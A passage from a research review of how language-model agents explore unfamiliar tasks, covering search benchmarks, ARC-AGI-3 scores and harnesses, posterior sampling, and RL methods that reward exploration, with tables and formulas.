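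- **Hidden function.** The model names a number between 0 and 10 and sees the function's value there. Seven peaks have heights of at most 5. An eighth has a height of 20, but it is so narrow that the function exceeds half that height over less than 2% of the range. The baseline spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the range and the rest near the best point found.
- **Tree.** The model starts at the root of a tree with 772 nodes, and it can query only neighbours of nodes it already knows. Three of the six branches at the root are traps, whose values start higher but soon almost stop rising. The other three start lower and climb steadily to 45. The baseline picks the next node at random, favouring nodes whose parent had a high value.
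- **Hidden clauses.** The model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that requires four particular variables to be right, and getting three of them right earns nothing. The baseline tries random settings for half its queries, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting found.

The table shows average scores on one version of each task, first with 36 queries and then with 48. Each average comes from at least 40 runs.

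| Searcher | Hidden function | Tree | Hidden clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.45 |
| Baseline | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.84 |

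GPT-5 came fairly close to the baseline on the function and the clauses but fell far behind on the tree. The tree was not especially hard. A trap starts at 2 and rises only to 3 at the next node, while a good branch starts at 1 and rises to 5. An agent could identify the good branches by looking two nodes deep in all six, which takes 12 queries, and then reach the end of a good one with ten more, for a total of 22.

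Picking a branch at random and following it for all 36 queries would score about 0.67 on average, because half the branches lead to 45 and the others reach only about 15 by then. GPT-5 scored 0.58, which is no better. JafariRaviz and colleagues looked most closely at runs by Qwen2.5-7B, which usually followed whichever branch it entered all the way to the end. On the hidden function, it spread out its first six or so queries and made the rest around a low peak.

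Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the baselines. Medium reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average in every column, although reasoning had usually improved exploration in bandit problems. Larger models didn't always do better. The small Qwen3-4B did much better than GPT-5 on the tree task but much worse on the other two.

### Checking the comparison

The baselines had an advantage because their designers knew how the tasks worked. Spending 80% of the queries on a broad sweep is a good way to find one narrow peak, but it would be wasteful on a function with a single wide hill. The models were told only that the function might have many local peaks. On the tree, they were told how the nodes were connected and that neighbouring values differed by at most 4, but not that some branches were traps.

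The baselines beat the models across a range of settings, not just when finely tuned. With 48 queries, the function baseline beat every model when it spent anywhere from 50% to 100% of its queries on the sweep. The clause baseline did so when it spent at least 30% of its queries on random settings, and the tree baseline did so across a wide range of preferences for high values.

A single version of each task is weak evidence, and GPT-5's results changed considerably on other versions. It scored 0.41 on a second hidden function with 36 queries, while the baseline scored 0.88. It beat the baseline on one of three additional clause problems, 0.83 to 0.74, and lost on the other two. It remained consistently weak on trees, scoring 0.67 and 0.61 on two more, where the baseline scored 0.93 and 0.89.

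JafariRaviz and colleagues also generated 50 versions of each task, but tested only Qwen2.5-7B on them. With 48 queries, it averaged 0.23 on the functions, 0.66 on the trees and 0.42 on the clauses, compared with 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the baselines. The gap is therefore well established for a small model from 2024. The evidence on GPT-5 is more limited and comes from the lowest reasoning setting, so we can infer little from it about what GPT-5 could do with its full reasoning.

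### Splitting the budget

Splitting the queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result often raised the score. With 48 queries on the tree, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with one run, 0.74 with two runs of 24 and 0.94 with four runs of 12.

Splitting one long run into separate runs cannot help an ideal searcher, because a single run could make all the same queries and find the same best value. It could also use the results of its first 12 queries to choose the next 12, which separate runs cannot do. The gain from splitting therefore shows that the models used their long runs poorly.

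Let $q(N)$ be the chance that one run with $N$ queries succeeds. Splitting the queries among $p$ runs is better if

$$1-\big(1-q(N/p)\big)^p>q(N)$$

Suppose a model succeeds 25% of the time with 24 queries and only 30% of the time with 48, because it has usually committed to one area by the 24th query. Two separate runs of 24 queries would succeed at least once 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of the time. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting the queries across runs helps whenever the chance of success $q$ is low enough and extra queries bring diminishing returns, with $q$ growing like $N^\alpha$ for $N$ queries and $\alpha<1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, two runs of half the length beat one long run as long as each short run succeeds less than about 59% of the time.

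The tree shows both the benefit and the limit of splitting a budget across runs. Half of the branches are good, so four runs that each choose one at random have a 94% chance of including a good one. Reaching the end of a good branch takes exactly 12 queries, so a budget of 48 is just enough for four runs. With a budget of 36, GPT-5 scored 0.93 with three runs of 12 queries and 0.65 with four runs of nine. Nine queries can reach a value of at most 33 out of 45, or 0.73. A developer who doesn't know how deep the good solutions are can't tell in advance how many runs to use.

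The gains were also less consistent on other tasks. On the hidden clauses with 48 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.78 with one run, 0.82 with two and 0.76 with four. Separate runs, like the repeated runs used to measure confidence, may not be possible outside a test environment.

### Summarizing the history

The second remedy was to replace the conversation with a summary at regular intervals. JafariRaviz and colleagues tried it only with Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries and the best number of summaries for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on the function, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the clauses. Across the 50 versions of each task, four summaries raised the average score to 0.36 on the function, 0.81 on the tree and 0.57 on the clauses.

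These summaries shortened the text but also added information and advice. For the hidden function, a program sorted all the earlier points and listed the unexplored gaps between them. The summary also described the model as a new agent taking over from another, and included a question about whether its predecessor had got stuck at a local peak. The tree summary included a warning against blindly continuing along the last path. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the tidier record, the fresh start and the advice, so any of them could explain the improvement.

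Other ways of condensing an agent's history have lowered performance. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems on agents that used GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B in text adventures. With every pairing of model and memory system, the agent completed fewer tasks than when it kept its full history. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 64% of its tasks with the full history and between 43% and 54% with a memory system. Liu and colleagues suspect that the systems discarded details the agent needed later. The summaries for the hidden function, by contrast, kept every query and its result.

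### What agents learn about their surroundings

Liu and colleagues built the text adventures to measure how much an agent knows about a place after working in it, which success rates don't show. Their test, Task2Quiz, has 30 worlds of 3 to 20 rooms each. An agent first carries out tasks such as fetching a key. A program chooses these tasks so that solving all of them leads the agent to as many reachable rooms and objects as possible. The agent then answers questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a door or box is locked.

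GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B only 34%, but Qwen3-32B answered more of the questions correctly (59%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1). GPT-5.1 did better on questions about where objects were (63%) than on questions about their properties (36%), such as whether a box was locked, which an agent often discovers only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues conclude that lack of exploration, more than poor memory, is the main obstacle.

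The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. If an agent never had the chance to observe a fact, the correct answer to a question about it is "non-answerable", so an agent that explored very little could get a perfect score by recognizing what it didn't know. Liu and colleagues found that many correct answers about directions and connections were of this kind, which may help explain Qwen3-32B's high score. A wrong answer means that the agent forgot or misread something it had the chance to see, or that it failed to recognize a gap in its knowledge. The share of questions that were unanswerable after each agent's run would measure exploration more directly.

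The agents also had no reason to look around, because they were told to complete a task and opening every box on the way would have wasted steps.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test that gave agents a reason to search. It placed GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on a five-by-five grid with a reward on one square. The models reached the reward in 95% to 100% of episodes when the prompt gave its location, but in only 27% to 86% when the location was unknown, depending on the model and the prompt.

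An agent starting in a corner can snake through every square of the grid in 24 moves, but the models often revisited squares, even though the prompt listed all their past moves. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's success rate from 70% to 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to 27%. These models are now several generations old, and the grid is useful mainly as a clear example of inefficient search.

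An agent can fail at a game that requires exploration for reasons other than exploring too little. Sasso and colleagues had GPT-4o play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. It correctly worked out that it should fetch a key, but it couldn't time its movements well enough to reach it, and it scored zero.

### Unfamiliar games in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 to test how agents handle unfamiliar environments. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by acting, and people can solve all the games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. Exploratory actions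 are included in that count, so an agent can't reach a high score by trying everything.

The best verified score was 0.51% at launch. The table shows selected results from ARC Prize's *Results*, as they stood on November 20, 2026.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 72.44% |
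| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 2.82% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100.00% |

The leading models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, while several smaller ones released in the same months remain below 10%. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard one, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the other, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also required the second kind of harness.

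Older models improved in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did better when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13%. Part of that gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result.

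An agent can score low on ARC-AGI-3 even if it is good at choosing what to try. If it forgets what a switch does, it has to test the switch again, and the repeated actions lower its score.

A good score doesn't require special training in exploration either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agent has no learned policy for exploring. It tests ideas about a game with short series of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

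The games leave out some difficulties of real exploration. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. If a button opens a door once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so an agent can learn what the button does from a single test. Bandit problems with random rewards and the noisy protein search require repeated tests.

### When exploring less is reasonable

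An agent that already knows a lot has less to discover, so counting its new actions can make it look greedy when it is choosing well. Suppose a coding agent has a solution worth 0.8, and another approach might produce one worth 1. Trying it takes 0.05 off the final value, and the agent can keep the first solution if the second fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25%, since success would add 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 10% should stop, while one that knows less about the problem and puts it at 50% should continue.

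GPT-6 Astra's games support this view. In the harness that kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works. It had thought AI might need far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

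Prior knowledge does less to justify the models' limited exploration in *Failing to Explore*. The models had to use a fixed number of queries and only the best one counted, so they had nothing to gain from querying nearly the same point again once the area had proved poor. In the tree task, expecting a rising branch to keep rising is a sensible first guess, but the long flat stretches gave the models plenty of evidence against it. However, JafariRaviz and colleagues designed the traps to penalize early commitment, so their results show that the models can get stuck, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

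Evidence from ordinary work is still limited. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, even though those attempts fell short of Epoch's standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 both score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at exploring games does not guarantee a thorough search for ideas. One possible reason is that models can see when an attempt at a game has failed, but get no such signal when their analysis is mediocre.

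More attempts might not have fixed the problem. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias could write five different analyses and still submit the wrong one.

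## What makes agents explore better?

Agents explore better when ordinary software takes over part of the work, such as keeping statistics or deciding which guess to test, and when training rewards them for what they find out as well as for immediate success. Most of these methods need a score after every attempt. Several also require restarting the same task, which is easy in a game but often impossible in real work. Training can raise an agent's average reward while making it more likely to abandon the best option early. Apart from one experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the training results here come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

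### Doing the statistics for the model

In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model gains if a program does some of the calculation. They built BanditBench, the collection of text-based problems that Schmied and colleagues later used. It has 16 ordinary bandit problems, with 5 or 20 options each, and two contextual ones, in which the best option depends on the situation. In the contextual problems, the model chooses one of 10 or 30 films to recommend to a user, given the user's age, job, home and five numbers describing their taste.

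The model received its history in one of three forms: a raw list of choices and rewards, a count and average for each option, or the two numbers UCB uses for each option (the estimated reward and the uncertainty bonus). In the last case, the model only had to add each option's two numbers and pick the option with the highest total.

The table shows win rates for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the study's other methods in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs. If a method had several versions, the table shows the best one.

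| Help given | Flash / Pro, ordinary problems | Flash / Pro, contextual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% / 45.5% | 0% / 7.1% |
| Counts and averages | 34.8% / 60.0% | not tested |
| UCB's two numbers | 32.2% / 59.6% | 46.4% / 64.3% |
| Five recorded UCB runs as examples | 50.2% / 56.4% | 60.7% / 25.0% |
| Fine-tuning on UCB runs | 65.6% / not tested | 89.3% / not tested |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 96.4% |

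The two UCB numbers helped most on the contextual problems, where the raw history is hard to use because every past reward came from a different user. On the ordinary problems they did no better than simple averages. Two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and 9B, did slightly worse with the UCB numbers than with the raw history.

The models didn't behave like UCB even when they were given the two numbers it adds to score each option. By round 1,000 of the problems with win-or-lose rewards, UCB had chosen the best option 65.0% of the time, while Flash had chosen it 10.7% of the time with averages and 16.8% with the UCB numbers. A program that has already computed both numbers can also add them, so on problems like these a developer would do better to let the program choose.

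### Posterior sampling from three model calls

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, left the strategy to an established algorithm and used language models to carry out its steps. The algorithm, posterior sampling, extends Thompson sampling from single choices to tasks with many steps. The agent keeps a written description of what it believes about its environment and how sure it is. Each attempt at the task is one cycle:

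1. Sample: a model reads the belief and writes down one specific guess about the environment that fits it.
2. Act: a model chooses every action in the attempt as if that guess were true.
3. Update: after the attempt, a model rewrites the belief to take account of what happened.

One test was a lock whose code has three different digits, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible codes. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether it is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or isn't in the code at all. Suppose the agent samples 1-2-3, enters it, and learns that 1 belongs elsewhere, 2 is not in the code, and 3 is in the right place. The 1 must then be in the middle, which leaves seven codes: 0-1-3 and 4-1-3 to 9-1-3. The agent records this in its belief and starts the next cycle by sampling one of the seven.

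The agent explores because it samples a guess from everything it still considers possible, instead of always acting on the most likely one. None of the three prompts includes an instruction to explore. Posterior sampling isn't always the fastest method, though. With seven codes left, entering 4-5-6 would test three candidates for the first digit at once, but the agent never tries it because 4-5-6 can't be the code.

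When GPT-4o made all three calls, posterior sampling had the lowest regret of the language-model agents on the lock (eight attempts, 20 codes) and on a version of the word game Wordle (six attempts, 40 words). The other agents included one that reread its past attempts and one that wrote itself advice after each attempt. In Wordle, the best of these other agents did not significantly beat posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it ran on DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

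Arumugam and Griffiths also used the five-button problem on which Krishnamurthy and colleagues had tested GPT-4. The result depended on the temperature of the model that samples the guess. At a temperature of 1 or less, the guess often favoured the button with the best record, so the agent was nearly greedy. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than classical Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, although with only 20 runs. The higher temperature led the agent to consider other hypotheses, and it then acted consistently on each one. In the experiments described earlier, a higher temperature only made choices noisier.

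Posterior sampling can't find an answer that the initial belief rules out. In a customer-service test, the agent had 20 turns to resolve a complaint, and GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, which sometimes left out the real cause. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included it, posterior sampling did far better than the other methods. But the other methods had no such list, so the comparison favours posterior sampling.

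Posterior sampling also needs a model that can plan when actions have random effects. In the RiverSwim task, the agent can stay near the start for a reward of 0.005 or swim against the current towards a reward of 1, but each stroke upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. On a river with three positions, posterior sampling failed with GPT-4o but matched the classical algorithm with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. On a longer river, o1-mini's planning also failed.

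### Proposing options and choosing among them

A language model can also be used only to explore or only to exploit. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested the two uses separately and found that models were good at suggesting options worth trying but less good at working out from numerical results which option was best.

In one test of exploitation, models received a finished history of choices and rewards and had to pick the best option now. When the right answer was the option with the highest average reward, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially with long histories, while GPT-5 mini was always right. Older models may therefore fail bandit tests partly because they use the evidence poorly.

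Contextual problems remained hard. In one, the situation was an object or animal in a room, the options were actions such as eating the item, and the numerical rewards didn't follow a straight line. Linear regression, which fits a straight line, picked the best action about 70% of the time. Every setup of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse, including those that gave the model only the most similar past cases. A Python interpreter helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a simpler numerical problem, but on this one GPT-4o did worst when it had the interpreter.

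To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked a model for a short list of candidates from a large set of options, then ran UCB on the list for 1,000 rounds. In a test with 943 users, 1,682 films and rewards scaled from 0 to 1, ten-film lists from Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B earned totals of 672 and 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, the models' lists earned 678 and 675, compared with 617 for a list of one random film from each genre.

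The models also did well at suggesting titles for research papers from their abstracts. The reward measured similarity to the real title. In the six fields that Harris and Slivkins highlight, five suggestions from GPT-4o led to an average reward between 0.68 and 0.83, while retrieved titles scored 0.39 to 0.52. The retrieval method was at a disadvantage because it could only offer the titles of other papers.

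The model proposed its candidates before seeing any rewards, so these tests measured useful prior knowledge more than the ability to learn by trial and error. Such knowledge can mislead, as Austin and colleagues found when they swapped the names of good and bad options. Running UCB on the list offers some protection by dropping candidates that turn out badly, but it can't find a good option the model left out.

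A language model can also set the strategy for a search. Bayesian optimization looks for the best settings of a process that takes a lot of time or money to test, by fitting a statistical model to past results. A fixed formula then picks the next point to test, balancing points with high predicted values against points where the prediction is uncertain. Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the formula with two Llama 3.3 70B agents. At each step, one agent divided the weight among four criteria: staying close to the best point so far, entering unexplored regions, spreading points out, and learning how the settings affect the result. The other agent proposed a point to match those weights.

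With 30 queries per problem, the pair was more stable than a single agent doing both jobs. It was competitive with standard formulas at tuning a machine-learning system and came close to them on a simulated robot task. It did worse on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long, narrow valley where progress is slow but steady. The strategy agent seems to have mistaken slow progress for being stuck and shifted weight from exploitation to exploration. More exploration is not always better. Writing the weights down lets a developer see when the agent makes this mistake.

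### Training on an algorithm's choices

For problems with a good known algorithm, a developer can train a model to copy it. Nie and colleagues recorded UCB's choices and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict each one from the history before it. The training minimizes

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a^{\text{UCB}}\mid \phi(H))\big]$$

where $H$ is the history, $\phi$ turns it into text, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to UCB's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives that choice a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9.

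The fine-tuned Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the win rates above show. Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy problems with five options, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard ones with twenty, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with averages in its prompt. The best format for the history differed between problems. On the ordinary problems, training on raw histories gave a win rate of 65.6%, while training on condensed ones gave only 28.3%. On the contextual problems, raw histories gave 28.6%, and adding UCB's numbers raised this to 89.3%.

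*When Greedy Wins* compares such imitation with reinforcement learning (RL) in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each RL training run uses a new bandit problem with different average rewards, so the model can't memorize which option is best, as it could if it trained on a single problem. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the model has to learn how to find the best option.

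The study used three rewards. One was the bandit's own noisy payout. Another replaced the payout with the chosen option's true average, scaled so that the best option earns 1 and the worst 0:

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\mu_{a_t}-\mu_{\min}}{\mu^*-\mu_{\min}}$$

A reward based on each option's true average removes luck from the signal, but only a designer who knows those averages can compute it. Another reward was 1 when the model made the same choice as the UCB algorithm and 0 otherwise. The 3B model learned from the UCB reward but did not improve with the true-average reward.

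A model trained by imitation to write out UCB calculations for rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and then often chose actions without using the results. The model trained with a reward for matching UCB's choices, without copying any calculations, stayed reliable on the same problems.

### How a better average can hide early abandonment

The trained 7B models earned far more than the untrained one, but part of the gain came from greedier choices. The table shows results from 64 runs of 300 rounds each, on new problems of the kind used in training, with five options. The last column counts the runs in which the agent never chose the best option from round 50 onwards.

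| Agent | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 of 64 |
| RL, bandit's payout | 1.01 | 91.7% | 1 of 64 |
| RL, true averages | 1.01 | 95.8% | 2 of 64 |
| RL, matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 5 of 64 |
| Fine-tuning on UCB runs | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 2 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 of 64 |

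The greedy rule is the clearest example of how an average can hide failed exploration. It earned as much as two of the trained models, even though it permanently abandoned the best option in a quarter of its runs. Committing quickly earned it enough extra reward in the other runs to make up for this, and abandoning the best option loses little reward when the second-best is nearly as good.

In this invented example, the bolder of two agents does better over short runs but worse over long ones. Suppose the cautious agent loses 30 points to exploration in every run of 300 rounds. The bolder agent loses only 10 points in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it abandons the best option and loses half a point every round, or 150 in total. Its average regret is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 150 = 24, which is lower than the cautious agent's 30. Over 1,200 rounds, however, each failed run loses 600 points, which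 raises the bolder agent's average to at least 69. The cautious agent might lose 40, because it has finished most of its exploring by round 300.

The counts in the table are too small to establish that the trained models abandon the best option more often than UCB does. Five runs against two could easily be chance. The model's written reasoning gives a better explanation of the risk. In 98% of its responses, the model that learned to match UCB used a formula with a small change from the real one:

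$$\hat\mu_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

The model's bonus for an option depends only on $n_a$, the number of times it has tried that option, so the bonus stops changing once the model stops choosing it. UCB uses the total number of tries, $t$, in place of $n_a+1$, so its bonus for a neglected option keeps growing. Suppose an option earned 0 on its only try, and $C=0.5$, as in the study. Its UCB bonus is 0.63 after five total tries and 1.19 after 300, so UCB would eventually prefer it to a well-tested option with an average of 1. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.42 unless the model tries the option again.

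The reward probably encouraged this. UCB mostly picks the option with the best average once it has gathered some evidence, and it did so in 83% of the first 50 rounds, the length of a training run. A model rewarded for matching UCB can therefore earn most of that reward by being greedy.

The untrained model did not abandon the best option in any of its 64 runs, but it still earned the least because it kept trying poor options. A developer therefore needs to look at both columns, and at runs longer than those used in training.

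### Rewarding success on later attempts

Ordinary RL rewards a single attempt, so an action that only helps the next attempt earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train agents on sequences of attempts at the same task. Their method, LaMer, restarts a failed task from the same initial state, up to three attempts in all. Between attempts, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, which it can read during the next attempt. Training maximizes

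$$J=\mathbb{E}\big[g_0+\gamma_{\text{traj}}\,g_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,g_2\big],\qquad g_n=\sum_t\gamma_{\text{step}}^t\,r_{n,t}$$

where $g_n$ is the discounted reward from attempt $n$, counting from 0, and $r_{n,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of that attempt. Both discount factors, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$, lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much a success on a later attempt is worth. At 0, only the first attempt counts.

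Suppose an agent has two attempts at a task, success is worth 1, and success on the second attempt is discounted by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$. A direct approach succeeds half the time and the agent learns nothing from it, so its value is $0.5+0.5\times0.5\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}$. An exploratory approach succeeds 40% of the time at first but raises the chance on the second attempt to 80%, so its value is $0.4+0.6\times0.8\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}$. Exploring is better if $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above about 0.43. At LaMer's default of 0.6, exploring is worth 0.69 and the direct approach 0.65.

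Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. For ordinary RL, it shows the strongest of four methods, which used the same number of attempts per training update.

| Task | No training, with written reflections | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
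| Sokoban | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Online shop | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

On MineSweeper, the LaMer agent later solved 54% of the tasks it had failed at first, while the agent trained with ordinary RL solved 6% of the tasks it had failed. The ordinary agent also varied its attempts less. However, LaMer's first attempts failed more often than the ordinary agent's on both MineSweeper and the shopping task, so ordinary RL is the better choice for these two tasks when an agent gets only one attempt.

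Exploration doesn't explain all of the gain. In Sokoban, the player can see the whole puzzle from the start, so a failed attempt shows only that the plan was bad. When LaMer's agents kept their past attempts but no reflections, their success within three attempts on Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%, below ordinary RL. On MineSweeper and the shopping task, LaMer stayed well ahead of ordinary RL without reflections, at 69.5% and 89.3%. The agents did best on all three tasks when they kept only their reflections, reaching 80.5% on MineSweeper.

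LaMer agents also did better than ordinary RL agents on some household tasks in ALFWorld that they had not trained on. They solved 81.0% of tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and 50.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%. Training took about twice as long as ordinary RL, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, ran a harder test of whether the skill carries over. They trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, then tested them on two games not used in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The reward was the number of successes in a sequence of attempts, and the agent kept the full record but was not told to reflect on it. On the third attempt, the 8B model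 solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind codes. It solved 45% and 21% after ordinary RL on the same training games, and 22% and 27% with no training.

The 14B model matched GPT-5.2 on these two games, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on the test itself, which biases the comparison in its favour. They also counted how many new maze positions an agent visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The 8B model visited 1.6 without training, 4.1 with ordinary RL and 4.7 with multi-attempt training. Ordinary RL produced most of the increase in exploration, so the advantage of multi-attempt training may come more from using what earlier attempts revealed.

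Other projects use variations of the same idea. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents in games against opponents and rewards only the final attempt, so agents aren't penalized for failing earlier ones. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), a second agent reads the record of past attempts and rewrites the first agent's instructions. The first agent carries only these instructions into its next attempt.

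### Rewarding exploration itself

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward an agent directly for what it discovers. A program extracts a list of $M$ checkpoints from the software that runs a simulated environment. These are places, objects and possible actions, such as a drawer that opens. Exploration checkpoint coverage is the share that the agent finds:

$$\text{ECC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\text{checkpoint } i \text{ found}]$$

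Simple text matching determines whether the agent has found a checkpoint, so scoring doesn't require a model. An agent that finds 7 of 20 checkpoints scores 35%.

Ye and colleagues first used the measure to test how well existing models explore. They placed each model in three environments: ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and a game with hidden crafting recipes. Each model had up to 100 steps and was told to learn as much as it could. Unlike the agents in Liu and colleagues' text adventures, these had no task to finish. Average coverage was 28.5% for Qwen3-4B, 49.3% for GPT-4.1 and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the models. Poor exploration is therefore not common to all language models.

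RL on tasks alone lowered coverage, from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, partly because agents stopped early. In one example, the task-trained agent looked at a bedroom once and declared that it was done. It had been trained to pursue goals but was given none here, so its low coverage may partly reflect an unfamiliar instruction. In the maze, where agents had a goal to look for, ordinary RL made them visit more new positions.

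The explorers then wrote down what they had learned, and an untrained Qwen3-4B used these notes to carry out tasks. Claude's notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's notes raised it by 2.0, while notes from every open model lowered it slightly. Ten steps of exploration also hurt performance in ALFWorld, so a few incomplete notes can apparently be worse than none.

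To train better explorers, Ye and colleagues rewarded the agent for completing a task in five out of six training runs, and in the sixth gave it no task and rewarded coverage. The table shows average task success in the three environments, first when the agent starts at once and then when it explores before it learns the task.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% / 24.2% | 23.4% / 21.2% |
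| Tasks only | 68.4% / 67.4% | 73.9% / 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% / 43.1% | 48.7% / 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 79.5% |

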